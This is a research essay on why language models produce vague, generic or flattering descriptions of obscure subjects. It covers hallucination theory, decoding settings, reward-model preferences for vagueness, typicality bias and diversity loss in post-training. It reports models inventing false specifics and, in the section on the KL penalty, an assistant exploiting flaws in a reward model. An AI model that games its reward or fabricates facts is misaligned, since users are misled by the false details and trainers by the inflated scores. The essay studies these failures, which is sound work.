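The term "regression to the mean" is misleading here because it comes from quantities like height, which can be averaged. If a statistician knows nothing about a man, the best estimate of his height is the average, which is itself an ordinary height. Birthplaces can't be averaged, but some towns are more common than others, so a model that falls back on the population will name a town such as "Leeds" or "Darlington" rather than write "a vibrant town with a rich heritage".

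Zucchet and colleagues' model was in this position during its stall, when it had learned the overall shares but nothing about individuals. If it had written a biography at that point, it would have filled in a definite university and employer, usually the wrong ones. Their experiments also showed that as soon as the model started to learn about individuals, its predictions about people absent from its training data became overconfident.

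### Facts that appear only once

A mathematical result makes the same prediction more precisely. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor of text must invent facts at a rate that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know" as an answer.

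Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no pattern helps to predict. A birthday is a good example, since nothing else about a person reveals it. For each question, the training text contains either the correct answer or "I don't know". Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as fairly likely and the total probability of those same answers in the true distribution of text.

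The share of examples that appear only once in a large sample is probably close to the share of future examples that haven't appeared at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the training examples give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else, about 20% of new examples will probably involve a person whose birthday wasn't in the training data. The model has learned that a date belongs there but has no information about which one is right, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

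With 100 million training examples, the two middle terms subtract only about 2 percentage points, so the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, training could lower the loss just by scaling the probabilities of those likely answers up or down.

A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would then be a terrible predictor of text, with a large δ. A generic statement such as "He made important contributions to engineering" is similarly safe. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to such statements, because it covers only correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". By the same logic, though, a pretrained model should use them about as often as human writers do in that kind of text, and not more often merely because it lacks the fact.

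The theorem also doesn't cover facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must get those wrong, though a model with limited capacity still might. It is hard to say how many facts appear only once in a web-sized collection. Kalai and Vempala mention public meeting notes as a likely source of such facts, and developers increase the number when they delete duplicate pages.

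### Do models really invent more when facts are rarer?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on lists of film facts such as an actor, a director and a year. As the share of one-time facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on 10,000 fictional biographies, and again found that more one-time facts led to more false statements.

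Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements without changing how many facts appeared only once. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning, the smallest T5 model's rate of false statements fell by about 40%. The repetition shifted the model's output toward facts it had already learned well and away from uncertain ones. In GPT-2, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

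These experiments support the link between rare facts and invented ones, but they can't show that a model is more likely to invent a fact than to write a vague sentence. Every biography in the training data included a birth date, a hometown and an employer, so the models had no vague sentences to copy. Zucchet and colleagues' biographies have the same limitation.

Finished chatbots do invent specifics when a question requires them. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none had the right title or year. But a chatbot asked for a biography can make general remarks instead, which a question about a title doesn't allow. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also specifies that invented dates are what we should expect from pretraining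 alone, before any further training.

### Could the training text itself be vague?

The argument so far assumes that human descriptions of obscure subjects contain plenty of specifics. Short encyclopedia articles usually do. For example, a three-sentence article on a minor footballer usually gives little except dates, clubs and a birthplace. But many obscure people and places get most of their coverage from company websites, tourist brochures and speakers' profiles, which contain far fewer specifics. If a model has learned that unfamiliar names usually appear in promotional text, it could produce generic praise just by imitating that text.

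This is the best argument for blaming pretraining, and none of these studies rules it out. It differs from regression to the mean because the model would be copying a vague kind of writing about as often as it appears in the training data. The effect should shrink when the prompt clearly calls for an encyclopedia article. The right test would use a pretrained model that hasn't been turned into an assistant. Researchers could give it the opening words of encyclopedia articles about unfamiliar people, sample the continuations without adjusting the probabilities, and count the specifics, true or false.

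If such a model wrote as many specifics as human authors do, the vagueness would have to come from a later stage. There is evidence that later stages change a model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a graph from OpenAI in which the pretrained GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matches its accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the match is much worse. An assistant's probabilities are therefore no longer simply those of its training text, although the graph doesn't concern vague writing. The settings used to sample words can change these probabilities again.

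Rarity therefore explains well why the right fact is missing, because the model may not have stored it or may be unable to recall it. But rarity doesn't explain why a general statement appears instead. If the model only imitated its training text, it would give a wrong specific fact about as often as human writers give the right one.

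## Do the settings used to generate text remove rare details?

A pretrained model's probabilities should roughly match how often people write specific and general statements, so something else probably makes general ones more common in its output. One possible cause is decoding, the procedure that picks each token. Many decoding settings make likely words even more likely, and developers use them partly to avoid strange or false output.

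### How the settings change the odds

The best-known setting is temperature, written T. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains. Higher temperatures make them more equal, and lower ones shift probability toward the tokens that were already more likely. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

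Three other settings delete unlikely options and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of options, such as the 20 most likely. Top-p adds options from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches p. Min-p keeps only options that are at least a certain fraction as likely as the most likely one, such as a tenth when min-p is 0.1.

Guides to using language models often recommend low temperatures for factual writing, which would include a description of an obscure inventor. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these guides rarely cite evidence.

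### One setting, two engineers

Suppose a model is about to state what an obscure engineer is known for. It assigns a probability of 0.10 to each of three generic phrases, such as "major contributions to engineering". It splits the remaining 0.70 among a hundred specific answers, such as particular brakes, signals and couplings, at 0.007 each.

For a famous engineer, the same three generic phrases also have a probability of 0.10 each, but one correct detail has all of the remaining 0.70. The table shows how often the model would write a generic phrase about each engineer.

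| Setting | Obscure engineer | Famous engineer |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 30% | 30% |
| T = 0.7 | 57% | 16% |
| T = 0.5 | 86% | 6% |
| Top-k 20 | 72% | 30% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 33% | 22% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 100% | 30% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0.5, the formula squares every probability before rescaling. The obscure engineer's specifics have a combined probability of 70%, but it is divided among a hundred details, so each generic phrase starts out about 14 times as likely as any one of them. Squaring raises that ratio to about 204. The famous engineer's 70% belongs to a single invention, whose probability rises to 94%. A developer who tested this setting only on famous people would conclude that it makes descriptions more specific.

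Min-p removes all 100 specific details about the obscure engineer and changes nothing for the famous engineer. Top-p at 0.9 removes only 14 of the 100.

This toy model covers a single choice. A real description takes many, and some, such as the word after "was born in", leave little room for a generic phrase. Most of the hundred specifics must also be false. If only one is true, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance that the model writes a false one from 69.3% to 13.9%, and the chance that it writes the true one from 0.7% to 0.14%. So when the model hasn't learned the fact, lowering T mostly removes errors.

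Lowering the temperature can help when the model has partly learned a fact. Suppose the true specific has a probability of 8% and the other ninety-nine specifics share 62%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the chance of the true one to 16%, because the false ones lose so much probability. Greedy decoding still never produces it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that temperature never changes the order of the options, so a specific that ranks below a generic phrase at one temperature ranks below it at all of them.

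The settings that developers recommend for their models vary widely. Pan and colleagues list several, which would have very different effects on the obscure engineer:

- OLMo models use a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, which would make the phrase generic 75% of the time.
- Recent Qwen models use top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95, for 74%.
- Gemma-4 models use top-k of 64 and top-p of 0.95, for 43%.
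- GPT-OSS models leave the probabilities alone, for 30%.

If decoding were the main cause of vague descriptions, a model like OLMo should become much more specific when someone gives it GPT-OSS's settings.

### What happens when researchers change the temperature

The closest experiment is also by Pan and colleagues, who asked four open models their 1,094 questions at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, with everything else fixed. The share of responses that gave both the common and the less common version of a fact, without errors, changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the change was not statistically significant for any model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share was 22.5% at temperature 0 and 22.7% at temperature 1.

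This counts against the idea that low temperatures remove rare details, but the prompt told the models to state every value they could recall. A request for a biography gives a model much more freedom to write something general. The experiment also didn't measure vague wording or praise.

Greedy decoding doesn't always make models vague about subjects they don't know. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave older models the start of a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an invented artist, and similar lists about other invented subjects. With greedy decoding, the models never declined to answer. Invented items made up about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, and much of the rest was repetition. In other tests, random sampling reduced the repetition but produced more false facts. However, a numbered list has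 no natural place for generic praise, so the models had little opportunity to be vague.

Lower temperatures can also make answers more accurate. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), answers to trivia questions became less varied but more often correct as the temperature fell. The toy model predicts this whenever most of the unlikely options are wrong.

When the prompt contains a source text, temperature usually matters little. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures from 0 to 1, and most models' scores for faithfulness to the source changed by only 0.01 or 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 at temperature 0 to 0.47 at temperature 1. One study of summaries even found lower odds of overgeneralizing at temperature 0.

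Two studies looked at how temperature affects writing style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to write 1,000 documents at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A classifier trained to recognize AI text became only modestly less accurate as the temperature rose. It relied on much the same features each time, and variety of vocabulary was always the most important. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either language it covered.

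Neither study counted specific details or compliments. But if low temperatures made AI prose recognizable, the text should have become much harder to recognize at T = 1.

### A decoding method that holds back rare facts

Anchored Decoding is an unusual method that its inventors designed to stop models from copying protected books. It combines a strong model, which may have memorized such books, with a weak model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, it finds the probabilities closest to the strong model's that stay within a set distance of the weak model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

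new probability ∝ (weak model's probability)^w × (strong model's probability)^(1−w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it grows when the user allows less distance. Suppose the strong model assigns a probability of 0.50 to an engineer's real invention and 0.20 to a generic phrase. The weak model, whose training data never mentioned the engineer, assigns 0.001 to the invention and 0.30 to the phrase. With w at 0.5, the invention goes from 2.5 times as likely as the generic phrase to about one-eleventh as likely.

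*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on biographies of the 183 people from FActScore, with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and a 1.8-billion-parameter model as the weak one. The setting k is the average distance allowed per token.

| Model or setting | Factual precision |
|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 9% |
| k = 0.5 | 24% |
| k = 1 | 43% |
| k = 2 | 52% |
| Strong model alone | 52% |

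The effect depended on how well known the person was. As k increased, precision recovered quickly for well-known people, but for rare and very rare people it rose more slowly and leveled off much lower. The strong model is unreliable about these people even on its own, so the decoding method doesn't cause the low ceiling. The slow recovery is more relevant to whether the method removes rare details, and He and colleagues warn that it may suppress correct but uncommon facts along with copied text.

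Precision doesn't measure whether errors or generic statements replaced the missing facts, and the sample biographies contain both. With a tight limit and a different weak model, the method gave specific but false details about the American novelist Alma Katsu, describing a salsa dancer born in Harlem in 1930 who helped found the New York City Salsa Club. In another example, the strong model produced generic praise on its own, without the restriction, writing that the South Korean singer IU is "known for her unique voice" and has won "numerous awards".

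Anchored Decoding is therefore good evidence that a decoding method can suppress rare facts, but weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because their usual settings don't pull them toward a less knowledgeable model.

### Low variety before sampling begins

Sampling at T = 1 often fails to restore variety in models that have been through post-training, which suggests that decoding isn't the main problem in those models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times, at T = 1, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A all 200 times. Yet when they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave the right proportions.

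The cause was the large gap in probability between the top two options. On some of these tasks, the favorite was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up, and the natural logarithm of those odds was above 14. A temperature of T divides this logarithm by T. For a 70/30 split the logarithm is 0.85, so restoring that split would take a temperature of at least 14/0.85, or about 16.5. OpenAI's interface allowed a maximum of 2.

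Jang and colleagues also compared three smaller models with their pretrained versions, using the same sampling procedure for both. They measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1. The distance averaged 0.19 to 0.20 for the pretrained models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the post-trained ones. The pretrained models weren't reliable samplers either, but post-training, which can sharpen the model itself, made them considerably worse.

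Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar change in longer outputs, including summaries and stories. They generated 16 outputs per prompt from different versions of Olmo 3, always at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. Two finished versions kept only 34% and 38% of the pretrained model's variety in meaning. The settings were identical, so they can't fully explain the loss, although a temperature of 0.6 may have magnified a smaller difference in the underlying probabilities.

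On story prompts, one version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more similar in meaning. A biography can also vary its words without adding information, for example by calling an engineer "pioneering", "visionary" and "influential".

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the drop in variety remained on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

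Raising the temperature helps to some extent. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that higher ones made outputs more varied. But more varied output doesn't necessarily resemble real text. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), an OLMo model matched the entropy, or unpredictability, of its training text only at a temperature of about 1.9. At that temperature, more of its output fell outside the range of real continuations.

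These studies measured variety, not rare facts, and a model that names the right invention every time lacks variety without being vague. The studies do suggest that post-training may leave few specifics for a low temperature to remove. Suppose post-training has raised the combined probability of the obscure engineer's three generic phrases from 30% to 95%. At T = 1, the model would then write a specific in one description out of twenty. At T = 0.7, it would do so in about one out of 300. The lower temperature removes most of the remaining specifics, but post-training has already removed far more.

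## Do human raters or reward models prefer vague answers?

Assistants usually learn from a reward model trained to imitate human raters, and the two can disagree. When researchers gave both the same pairs of answers, the reward models chose the vague answer more often than the people did. So if post-training makes generic phrases more likely, the usual explanation, that raters like smooth generalities, may be incomplete.

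### How choices between answers train an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes OpenAI's version of post-training. A model already fine-tuned on examples typically writes four to nine answers to each prompt. People rank the answers from best to worst, and developers train the reward model on the rankings.

A reward model gives each answer a single number. The number means little by itself, but the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

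P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives a high probability to the choices raters made.

The formula contains no check on facts. If a rater chose a biography because its details were right, the training data records only the choice, not the reason. The reward model may instead learn to favor something easier to detect, such as length or headings. The choices are also noisy. In an Anthropic study, researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

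Next, developers train the assistant to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The assistant's probabilities are π, and π_ref is the same model's probabilities before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the penalty for moving away. Without the penalty, the assistant could end up giving whatever answer scores highest, even nonsense that exploits a mistake in the reward model.

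The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO aims for a solution of the same form.

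### The same pairs, judged by people and by models

The most direct evidence on vagueness comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which studied five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Vagueness here means making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In one of the paper's examples, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being".

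Vague and specific answers usually differ in other ways too, so the researchers made matched pairs. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer as an overview that touched on more topics in less detail. It then rewrote the overview at about the same length, making it concrete again by going deeper into the most relevant topic. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any quirks GPT-4o adds when rewriting should appear in both.

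Each feature had 100 questions. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) also judged the pairs, because developers often use such models in place of human judges. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human verdict.

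The reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of the pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. Disagreement was also above half for jargon, but only about 15% for lists. It averaged 39.4% across the five features. The three AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

In one example, the question was how language researchers have studied programs that ask clarifying questions. The specific answer mentions the shift to models such as BERT and GPT, and suggests training on dialogues that contain ambiguities. The vague answer calls the topic "a multifaceted research area" and lists headings with little under each. People preferred the specific answer, but the preference model preferred the vague one.

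In this example, the vague answer is a list and the specific one is prose. The models chose the list in 89.5% of the pairs that tested formatting, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists.

The human verdicts on vagueness also need some caution. All the vagueness questions were about language-processing research. People had written 78 of them for an earlier dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 22 more. Judging the answers took specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers did it themselves instead of using the paid online raters who judged the other four features (Appendix A of the paper).

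The researchers agreed with one another more than the paid raters did, scoring 85.7% on a scale where three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The paid raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on agreement with the user, so their majority votes may be mostly noise. But the researchers knew what the study was about and could probably recognize the vague rewrites. Experts are also likely to care about details in their own field. A paid rater comparing two biographies of an unknown railway engineer can't easily tell a true detail from an invented one, and might choose differently from an expert.

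The study measured a preference for vague wording, but it didn't include obscure subjects, count lost facts or look at praise of the subject.

### How a weak preference can become a strong one

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature correlated with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was weakly negative for people's choices (−0.12) and moderately positive for a reward model's (+0.36).

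The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer had list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models can turn small imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

That explanation fits lists better than it fits vagueness. The link between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the Skywork sample as in the test pairs, so the training data don't seem to contain a strong preference for vagueness that the reward models could have copied. The reward models may have picked up this preference indirectly, for example because broad answers cover more topics and look better organized.

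Even a reward model that fits its raters' choices exactly can lead to an assistant that favors generic answers much more strongly than the raters do. Suppose two biographies differ only in that one names the engineer's invention and the other uses a generic phrase, and raters choose the generic one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the generic version 0.20 higher. If the assistant was equally likely to write either version before training, and β is 0.1, the solution above multiplies the odds of the generic version by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The assistant will then write the generic version 88% of the time.

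Raters' preferences alone are therefore not enough to explain vague answers. Raters may favor such answers only slightly, or even disfavor them, and the reward model can add its own bias. Training the assistant then amplifies whatever bias the scores contain.

Raters might still plausibly favor vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that raters penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

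### Retraining reward models to reject vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the preference. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make only the losing answer vague. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 of these pairs.

The reward models' disagreement with the human majority on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 36). The share of pairs in which they chose the vague answer fell by about 30 points. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

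The same method reduced disagreement on jargon by 17.1 points. Disagreement changed little for length and rose slightly for lists and for agreeing with the user, but all three changes were within the margin of error. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the vague answer from about 61% to 38.5%.

This is an easy fix for a large part of the problem, but the test favored the reward models. GPT-4o had made both the training and test pairs with the same instructions, so the models may partly have learned to recognize its style of vagueness. Even so, their scores conflicted with human judgments on more than a quarter of the vagueness pairs.

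The new training pairs also don't distinguish true details from false ones. A reward model trained on them might favor any biography full of dates and names, even when those details are invented. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't use the corrected reward models to train an assistant, so we don't know whether its answers would become more specific.

### A preference for typical text

Raters could also push an assistant toward generic text by favoring familiar wording, even if they don't prefer vagueness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favor familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed statements more believable. They measure how typical a text is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it.

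They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and ε(x) depends only on the prompt. The strength of the bias is α. If it is zero, raters don't care how typical an answer is.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token, and tested whether the more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

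More typical answers were more likely to win. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a predicted chance of winning 17 to 19 percentage points higher than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. When the analysis included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

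Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clumsy or badly organized answer is both less probable and less helpful, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four preference datasets. Five pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. However, this check didn't control for correctness, and not all the preferences came from humans. GPT-4 labeled one dataset, and another, Skywork, combines labels from different sources.

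Typical text can be specific. Almost any biography of Einstein mentions relativity, for example. Typicality bias should therefore discourage specific details mainly when the subject is obscure, as a low temperature does, but the HelpSteer analysis didn't test this.

### Why a reward for typical text sharpens the model

The effect on the assistant follows from substituting the biased reward into the earlier solution:

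π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^((r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x))/β)

The last term, ε(x), is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The middle term simplifies because e^((α/β) ln π_ref) is just π_ref^(α/β). Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

Any positive α therefore raises the pretrained probabilities to a power above 1. If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model. When α equals β, the power is 2, the same as at a temperature of 0.5. In the earlier toy model, that temperature raised the obscure engineer's share of generic phrases from 30% to 86%.

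This explains why likely text would become even more likely, which Wikipedia's regression-to-the-mean hypothesis did not. It also works even if no rater dislikes specific facts. Since r_true is still in the formula, a specific answer can get a high reward if raters value it enough.

How much raters would have to value specific facts is very uncertain, because α multiplies the log-probability of a whole answer in the derivation, but the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 come from averages per token. Suppose that naming the invention makes a biography 14 times less probable than using a generic phrase. If 0.57 applied to whole answers, raters would have to prefer the specific biography on its merits 82% of the time to keep its odds from falling. If it applies to the average over a 100-token biography, 50.4% would be enough. The derivation gives a good reason to expect some sharpening, but the HelpSteer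 estimates don't show that the effect is large.

### Which training stage removes the variety?

If preferences were the main cause, most of the loss of specific detail should come after the model is fine-tuned on examples. Several studies have compared the training stages, but their results disagree, and they measure variety rather than specific detail.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety after each stage of Olmo 3's post-training (fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning). The two finished versions had lost similar amounts of variety, but at different stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares two sizes of OLMo-2 on story writing. It uses the branching factor, a measure from *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) that is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

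| Model | Change during fine-tuning | Change during DPO | Change during final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% | not reported |
| OLMo-2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% | not reported |

The Olmo 3 figures are percentages of the pretrained model's variety. Fine-tuning reduced variety the most in three of the four models, and DPO did in the fourth. In another set of models, *Beyond Surface Alignment* also found the largest drop during fine-tuning, when the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35.

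Jang and colleagues found a steadier decline in OLMo-2. The distance between the requested and actual distributions rose from 0.236 in the pretrained model to 0.321 after fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning and DPO produced the two largest increases, which were about equal.

They also found a large change in Mistral-7B, which, according to public descriptions, had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its distance rose from 0.20 before post-training to 0.45 after. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a Qwen model trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, did slightly better than the original, at 0.168 compared with 0.203.

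Karouzos and colleagues think the training examples explain much of the disagreement. The examples for Olmo 3 Think came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version drew on more sources, including several GPT models, and kept more variety after fine-tuning. DPO then reduced variety more in Instruct, probably because Think had little left. A stage can therefore seem to have little effect on variety because an earlier stage already removed most of it.

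The amount of fine-tuning matters too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three versions of a model with increasing amounts of fine-tuning for mathematics. The entropy of their next-token probabilities fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024. Between the second and third versions, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), fine-tuning on worked solutions raised a mathematics model's branching factor above that of the pretrained model, while reinforcement learning made the output more constrained. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety and that its effect depends on the model and the data. It also cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues,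 in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to remove much variety. When the developers of Olmo 3 applied it directly to the pretrained model, without the other two stages, the models kept 93% of the variety on average. These models were rewarded for tasks such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, so the result may not apply to rewards based on human taste. The models were also much less accurate, solving 50–61% of school mathematics problems in one test, compared with 93% for the Think version.

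In *Verbalized Sampling*, a different prompt recovered much of the variety that a model had lost in post-training. The variety score of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 22.5% (out of a maximum of 100%) before post-training to 5.3% after DPO. When the researchers asked the model for several answers with a probability for each, the score was about 15%. The experiment didn't test whether this prompt also recovers rare facts.

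The large losses during fine-tuning suggest that preferences aren't the only cause, because this stage uses neither a reward model nor choices between answers. But preferences could still have contributed indirectly, because the models that wrote the examples for Olmo 3 had been through post-training themselves. If preference training had made their writing more generic, Olmo 3 could have learned to imitate it before its own preference training began. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a pretrained model, one on human descriptions of obscure people and the other on a chatbot's, then counting the specifics each one writes.

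## Why is the filler flattering and not merely vague?

A model with no facts about a river can write that the river is of interest to researchers, as in the Haolai passage. That statement is empty but hardly flattering, so a shortage of facts doesn't by itself explain the praise. Perhaps most of the training text is favorable, or obscure subjects wrote much of the text about themselves. Raters and AI judges may reward a positive tone, or the request may lead the model to argue for its subject. The evidence for all four explanations is indirect.

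### Are models more positive than people?

How positive language models sound compared with people depends on what they are writing. Many researchers measure tone with VADER, a program that uses a word list and rules to score text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average sentence scores of 0.135 for human text, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o was much more positive than people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that model-written chat was significantly more positive than human chat, with OpenAI's o3 closest to the human level.

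The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), however, reports that studies consistently find AI text more neutral than human text but disagree about whether it is more positive. The difference seems to depend on genre, since AI-written news contained less fear and anger than human-written news, while AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human-written ones.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts. The English texts became more negative, but a set of very short German texts became much more positive.

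General cheerfulness is therefore a poor explanation for the praise. These studies also measured the tone of the whole text, which partly reflects its topic. An account of a mining disaster will score as negative even if it calls the mine's owner a visionary.

### Is the training text mostly favorable?

Wikipedia's editors suggest that models learn to praise from the way the internet describes famous people. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) offer a more detailed version of this idea, citing psychological research suggesting that favorable information is more alike than unfavorable information. Their example is a wealthy person who donates to a hometown, attends a celebrity gala and supports the arts. Criticisms of the same person might concern factory conditions, tax evasion and opinions about democracy, which have little in common. Similar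 statements reinforce one another in training, so Scholten and colleagues predict that models will lean toward praise of whatever they describe, though they didn't test this.

Sharpening strengthens the argument. Suppose half of a model's possible remarks about an engineer are favorable and half are critical. The favorable half consists of three stock phrases with a probability of 16.7% each, and the critical half consists of forty complaints at 1.25% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100%, as a temperature of 0.5 does, raises the favorable share from 50% to 93%. The training text therefore needn't contain more praise than criticism, as long as the praise is more repetitive.

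But neutral phrases can be repetitive too. If "worked on the railways" started out as likely as each phrase of praise, sharpening would raise its probability just as much. The argument explains why a model might generate praise for an engineer rather than criticism, but not why it would generate praise rather than something neutral.

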